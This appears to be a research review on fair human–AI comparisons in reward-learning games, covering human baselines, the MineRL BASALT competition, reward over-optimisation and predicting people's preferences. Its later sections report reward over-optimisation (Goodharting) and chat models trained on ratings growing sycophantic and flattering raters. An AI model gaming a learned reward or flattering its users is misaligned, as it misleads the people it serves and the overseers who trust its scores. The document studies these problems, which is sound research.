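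People finished the original game in 1.8 minutes on average. They took 4.3 minutes when plain blocks replaced the pictures, and 6.1 minutes when the dangers looked like coins and ice cream, and the key and door looked like dangers. Hiding the plain blocks among decoys raised the time to 7.7 minutes, and removing all these visual cues raised it to about 20 minutes.

Much of the human advantage came from guessing the reward. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 people did so when both were plain blocks. People playing the original had recognised a key and a door, which someone who watched only that version might have mistaken for learning the reward function very quickly.

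In a smaller game, Dubey and colleagues compared people with a curiosity-driven reinforcement learning program. People needed about 3,000 actions with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about 4 million with either. Changing the pictures therefore halved people's lead in sample efficiency, from roughly 1,300 times fewer actions than the program to 600 times fewer.

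The program also had some built-in preparation. It needed nearly twice as many actions when platforms and ladders of the same kind no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network treats similar patterns alike. A current language model has been trained on text about keys and doors, so its performance would probably drop under more of these changes than the program's did.

Preparation can also mislead. Another of their games showed a robot and a princess on screen and had rewards in hidden places. People assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much. Qiu and colleagues found that untrained Gemma 2 9B was less accurate in the flight game when the user's tastes were further from the model's prior assumptions.

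In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed a general way to compare learners fairly. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are. If two learners start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Without those controls, a developer can get a high score by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice.

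Chollet therefore wants tests to rely only on knowledge people are born with, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and space. This rules out language and even arrows. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this standard, but no testbed that teaches in words can meet it. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that people can't set aside what they already know during a test.

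Experimenters can at least make sure that earlier knowledge doesn't reveal the answer, as the robot game does by changing what the colours mean for each teacher. They can also report how much the messages improve each learner's score, and how much preparation each learner had before the lessons. Word lists and other hand-built features favour the model, as does training on similar games. To control for both, the designers should finish the model before they see the test games, or give people comparable practice.

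### Which people, and how many attempts?

Low pay and inattention lower the human baseline, which favours the models, while removing weak players raises it. Sumers and colleagues kept everyone, while Colas and colleagues excluded the two participants who completed no levels in at least three of their five games. Their participants typically earned $10.41 an hour, and ARC Prize paid roughly eight times as much. ARC Prize also dropped or revised any game that proved too difficult for people, which favours the humans.

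An average can also obscure large differences between players. In the video game relational, a quarter of the people who played without advice learned about as efficiently as the model, while 40 percent couldn't complete even two of the four levels. Whether the model outperforms people in this game therefore depends on which players it is compared with.

Critics of AI sometimes compare it with an idealised person, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony and social situations. People agreed with the official answers only 69.7 percent of the time on average, so a model that scored 80 percent would be above the human average even though it fell 20 points short of a perfect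 score. Assigned rewards make the official answers in a reward-inference testbed more reliable, but researchers still have to measure how often people reach them.

The number of attempts matters because the best of several tries is usually better than a typical one. Dubey and colleagues averaged their program's results over five successful runs, leaving out any that failed. Their human results have a similar weakness in the hardest version, where many people gave up even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Experimenters should fix the number of attempts in advance and count failures for both people and models.

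### Knowing and showing

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with babies and animals. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies their distinction between competence (what a creature knows) and performance (what it does). Babies look longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface, so they do seem to expect things to fall. When they drop their toys, the reason may be clumsy hands rather than ignorance of gravity.

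A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He still never mastered its grammar, which is much better evidence of a real limit than a failure to speak English would have been.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. Colas and colleagues gave their model a human limit by imposing a delay on it. Hiding the score from people in the robot game would give them a machine limit.

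Adapting the task is useful when a learner has the knowledge but can't use it in the usual way. In the flight game, people beat Gemma 2 9B at recommending flights, but not when Qiu and colleagues compared their ratings of the user's preferences. Comparing recommendations measures who would be the better assistant, while comparing ratings comes closer to measuring who has learned more about the reward function.

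### A fairer robot game

Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same items, answer options and scoring, letting people see everything they need, and publishing the full procedure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, asks for the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. In the robot game, this advice would lead to an experiment like the following:

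1. Recruit all the teachers through one service, unlike in the original, and assign each at random to a person or a model, without saying which.
2. Tell human learners that only colour and shape matter, since the models' designers built that in.
3. Divide the human learners into four groups, with the score shown or hidden, and with either eight seconds of steering or unlimited time to click on the objects they want.
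4. Add a group of people who receive no messages.
5. Decide beforehand what counts as inattention, and publish the results with and without the inattentive pairs.

The group with a hidden score and unlimited time would be the right comparison for the pragmatic model. The other three would show how much the score and the time limit had affected the original human average. At the rates Sumers and colleagues paid in 2020, four groups of 104 pairs would cost at most $2,080 in wages and bonuses.

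### When the question is usefulness

An engineer may object that it doesn't matter if the model practised on thousands of customers or never gets tired, because someone choosing a travel assistant just wants to know which one books the right flight. On this view, handicapping the model would only make the result less useful.

Firestone accepts that building capable machines is a different aim from finding out whether they resemble people. Ying and colleagues similarly distinguish human-level performance, which means matching people's scores, from human-like performance, which includes similar mistakes and doubts. They say their recommendations may not apply when the aim is to surpass people, and that copying human errors could be harmful in tasks with correct answers.

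The objection is right about that question, but a practical comparison has two conditions of its own. First, the model must keep its advantages in actual use. Training on thousands of conversations meets this condition if real customers resemble the simulated ones, but the robot game's word lists wouldn't help a household robot whose owner talks about laundry. Second, people must work as they normally would. A human assistant can take notes, ask questions and spend more than eight seconds on a decision, so a model that beats hurried online workers may still be less useful than a competent travel agent.

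## Do results with assigned rewards carry over to what people want?

Sumers and colleagues could score the robot game exactly because its assigned reward gave them a list of correct weights. When people bring their own preferences, as a travel agent's customers do, researchers have to estimate the right answers from people's ratings, choices or words, which don't always agree.

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four chat models, then rated them on a 100-point scale and ranked them. The top-rated model ranked first only 68.8 percent of the time. A learner that knew the ratings perfectly and used them to predict the rankings would therefore name the wrong favourite almost a third of the time. The participants' general wishes were steadier, since 92 percent still agreed with what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave.

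A learner can predict an inconsistent person's choices more accurately than that person repeats them. Someone who picks the same one of two flights 80 percent of the time will repeat an earlier choice with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a learner that always predicts the usual choice will be right 80 percent of the time.

A reward function estimated from someone's answers may also have the wrong form. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) surveyed people about separate attributes of policy proposals and turned each person's answers into a value function. It later excluded 224 trials in which the person's first choice was not the best proposal under that function, even though the best proposal was on the screen. The function may not reflect how people combine the attributes, or people may have chosen carelessly.

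Preferences can also change while someone is measuring them. *Capturing Human Cognitive Styles with Language* (2025) describes a 2004 experiment in which people chose between two job offers and their preferences shifted towards the one they chose. Similarly, a traveller who has never thought about legroom may form a view only when the assistant asks.

Most of the games avoid these problems by making assumptions that may not hold elsewhere.

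| Assumption | In the games | Outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Few features | Eight weights for a flight | A traveller wants to land near a cousin's house |
| Additive rewards | Each feature adds a fixed amount | Arriving early matters only before a meeting |
| One sincere teacher | The teacher earns more if the learner does well | A family disagrees, or an adviser is selling something |
| Low stakes | A bonus of up to $1.00 in the robot game | A mistake costs someone a job or their savings |
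| No reason to game the score | The robot can only collect objects | A chatbot can flatter the people who rate it |

### BASALT: tasks without a reward function

The MineRL BASALT competition, which Shah and colleagues launched in 2021, gave entrants no reward function. Instead, entrants received English descriptions of four tasks and recordings of people doing them in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build with blocks. The tasks are to find a cave, make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build a pen and get two animals of the same kind into it, and build a house in the style of a village without harming the village.

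The organisers recorded the finished agents in test worlds that the entrants had not seen. Human judges read the task description, watched videos of two agents and decided which had done better. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these verdicts into scores. It keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the estimate and a loss lowers it, with larger changes when the result is surprising or the agent has played few matches. To combine the tasks, the organisers calculated

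normalised rating = (*x* − μ) / max(σ, 1),

where *x* is the agent's rating on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings on that task. They then averaged the results over the four tasks. Dividing by at least 1 stops tiny differences from deciding the competition when all the agents do about equally badly on a task.

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in the first year, according to Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. The top three teams' average scores were 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, close enough that another round of judging might have changed their order. Even the best agents found caves much less often than people do.

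The third-placed team trained a reward model that predicted which of two video clips was preferable with over 80 percent accuracy on every task. Training an agent on this reward did not visibly improve its behaviour, so the team left the reward model out. To save time, the team had labelled the clips using a rule that ranked human play above an agent's play and later clips above earlier ones. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to recognise human-looking play without learning what makes a good waterfall.

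*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2022 results, based on 3,049 comparisons by 65 judges. The winning team, GoUp, scored 0.73, while two human players scored 2.17 and 2.43. GoUp's agent used trained image detectors to find a building site, then built the house with a fixed script. The team KAIROS learned a reward function from human preferences, as the organisers had hoped, but scored −0.36, slightly below the −0.32 of a simple baseline that copied the demonstrations.

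The human baseline was unusually strong because both players were experts from the research team, according to *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). *BEDD* turned the competition into a permanent benchmark with 13,928 recordings of human play and all the judges' comparisons, which researchers can use to compare a new agent with 17 earlier players without repeating all the judging. The judges' answers to detailed questions also showed that GoUp made waterfalls almost as reliably as people but chose worse places for them and took worse pictures.

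The most recent results come from Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. In their system, Mirror, a video model trained on recordings of people playing Minecraft predicts what the screen would show next if the task were going well. A second model learns by trial and error which keys and mouse movements produce those pictures. It needed five hours of play and no reward function. The table gives success rates.

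| Task | People (%) | Mirror (%) | GoUp's partly scripted agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 95 | 82 | 36 |
| Waterfall | 100 | 36 | 36 |
| Animal pen | 95 | 0 | 18 |
| House | 100 | 0 | 91 |

Every method that relied on learned behaviour failed completely at the pen and the house. The samples were probably small. *BEDD* prescribes eleven test worlds per task, and all the agents' percentages are multiples of one eleventh, so 82 percent is probably nine successes out of eleven. Ryu and colleagues counted successes, but the benchmark's rules call for human comparisons, so these figures don't show whether people found the waterfalls beautiful.

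Human judges make BASALT more realistic, because they can penalise an agent for trampling a farm even if nobody thought to write a rule against it. But judging is slow and expensive. The 2022 comparisons took 273 hours in total, more than five minutes each, while a program can score the robot game instantly. TrueSkill ratings also depend on who else took part, so the winning scores of 0.67 in 2021 and 0.73 in 2022 can't show whether agents improved.

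Failures in BASALT are also harder to explain. An agent that builds no house may have misunderstood the task, or it may know what a house looks like but be unable to place the blocks. Although the tasks have no reward function, the organisers chose them, and nobody in the competition wanted the results, such as a waterfall, for themselves. BASALT therefore tests vague assigned goals more than personal preferences.

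### When a learned reward stops helping

An agent trained on a learned reward function seeks the outcomes that the function scores highest, including any that it scores too high by mistake. At first, the learned reward and the true reward usually rise together. Later, the learned reward may keep rising while the true one falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or Goodharting. The robot game hardly tests for this, because the learner only chooses among 124 hauls.

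A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, proposed a benchmark that would measure it:

1. Record people who are new to a video game and are trying to get a high score, but playing badly enough that copying them would not work well.
2. Show the agent what they saw and did, but not their scores.
3. Let the agent play in their place, still without seeing the score.
4. Measure the agent's true score.

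Over-optimisation would then be the agent's highest true score during training minus its true score at the end. In a harder version, the agent would help a second player, a program trained to imitate a person. The agent would not have seen the recordings, so it would have to work out its partner's goal during play.

A researcher replied that public recordings of people playing Atari games already allow much the same test, and that learning human values is unlikely to be the main difficulty for advanced AI. The proposer answered that nobody had standardised the details. In the forum thread *databases of human behaviour and preferences*, Charlie Steiner objects that it is "a little dull" to use a game score as a stand-in for human values, and prefers games with aesthetic choices. Such games would be closer to what people care about but would lack the exact score that makes over-optimisation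 easy to measure.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured over-optimisation in story writing. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on grades from another copy of itself, and used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, as the expert. The expert's scores for the stories rose, then fell within a few hundred training steps. Even at their peak, the scores had risen by only about 3 points, or 8 percent of the 39-point gain from training directly on the expert's scores.

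Repeatedly retraining the grader on the expert's written evaluations of new stories let the writer achieve about 80 percent of the possible improvement, with up to 20 times fewer evaluations than direct training. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores went wrong sooner, which suggests that written feedback makes a learned reward more robust as well as quicker to learn. But the expert was a model, so these results show how well the grader learned another model's preferences.

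A model trained on real people's ratings can learn the wrong thing even when the ratings are accurate. Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's preferences made chat models more sycophantic, and that participants rated sycophantic replies higher. A model that flatters its users has learned what they reward in a short conversation, but they might not want flattery in the long run.

### Predicting people's own choices

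Several recent studies have tested predictions about people's own preferences. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked 450 people to choose between responses to moral dilemmas and 449 people to choose between films. Each person made 20 choices. A language model listed reasons for choosing each option and condensed them into ten features, such as emotional depth. An additive model restricted to these features predicted held-out choices better than one restricted to ten random features, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. This somewhat supports the short feature lists in the games.

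After each choice, some participants also saw what the system had inferred about them, such as that they love humour, and could correct it. Removing wrong inferences raised accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not help for films. Changing the strength of each inference raised it by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The corrections helped most after only a few choices. Lin and colleagues had found the same pattern with assigned rewards, where words were most useful early and choices mattered more later.

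However, participants preferred the film summaries that included their corrections even in the condition where the corrections did not improve accuracy. People's approval of a description of their tastes is therefore poor evidence that the description will predict what they choose.

Conversation helped much less in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026). A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and they then answered 25 questions about dilemmas. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0 percent of their answers from the full interview and 39.2 percent with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7 percent of the time.

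The interviews seem to have lacked the evidence GPT-5 needed. Claude Opus 5.5 checked GPT-5's errors on the multiple-choice questions and found that in 85 percent of them, nothing in the interview distinguished the person's answer from the alternatives. The interviewer asked about general psychological themes, whereas teachers in the robot game talk about the objects the learner will meet. Success in that game therefore doesn't show that a model can infer a preference from a conversation about something else.

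As the strong result for the most common answer suggests, real people have many tastes in common, whereas experimenters often draw assigned weights at random. Qiu and colleagues found that untrained models did well with real travellers because most of them prefer cheap flights. Kirk and colleagues found something similar when they compared a chat model trained on everybody's ratings with one that also adapted to each user. People rated the second only 1.46 points higher out of 100. Games with random weights therefore probably exaggerate how much an assistant gains by learning about the individual.

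The same study casts doubt on simulated users, which often replace people in this field. GPT-4o, playing each participant, ranked the four chat models in nearly the same order as people did overall. But it identified a participant's favourite only 40.1 percent of the time when it read that person's conversations, and 32.3 percent when it held its own conversations, compared with 25 percent by chance. Newer models may do better, but a simulated user that matches the overall ranking can still predict an individual's preferences poorly.

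There is less evidence about pragmatic inference with real users. In 196 of 290 choices in *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), people preferred replies that took account of what a user had implied. The researchers chose the pairs of replies after seeing the results of an earlier experiment, so the preference may be weaker in general.

### Why test on simple games first?

When a prediction about a real person fails, the person may have been inconsistent, the conversation may have lacked the necessary evidence, or the model may have misinterpreted it. Su and colleagues needed a second model to review the transcripts and identify the cause. In the robot game, the experimenters know the reward and have every message, so they can check what an ideal learner could have inferred. A model that can't learn nine reward weights from a sincere teacher who talks only about them is unlikely to learn a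 stranger's tastes from casual conversation.

Even so, a model can fail the simple game and still serve real people fairly well, as the untrained models in the flight game did by relying on what most travellers like. Passing the simple game is therefore necessary to show that a model learns from the person it is serving. That learning matters most to a customer who wants the expensive flight.
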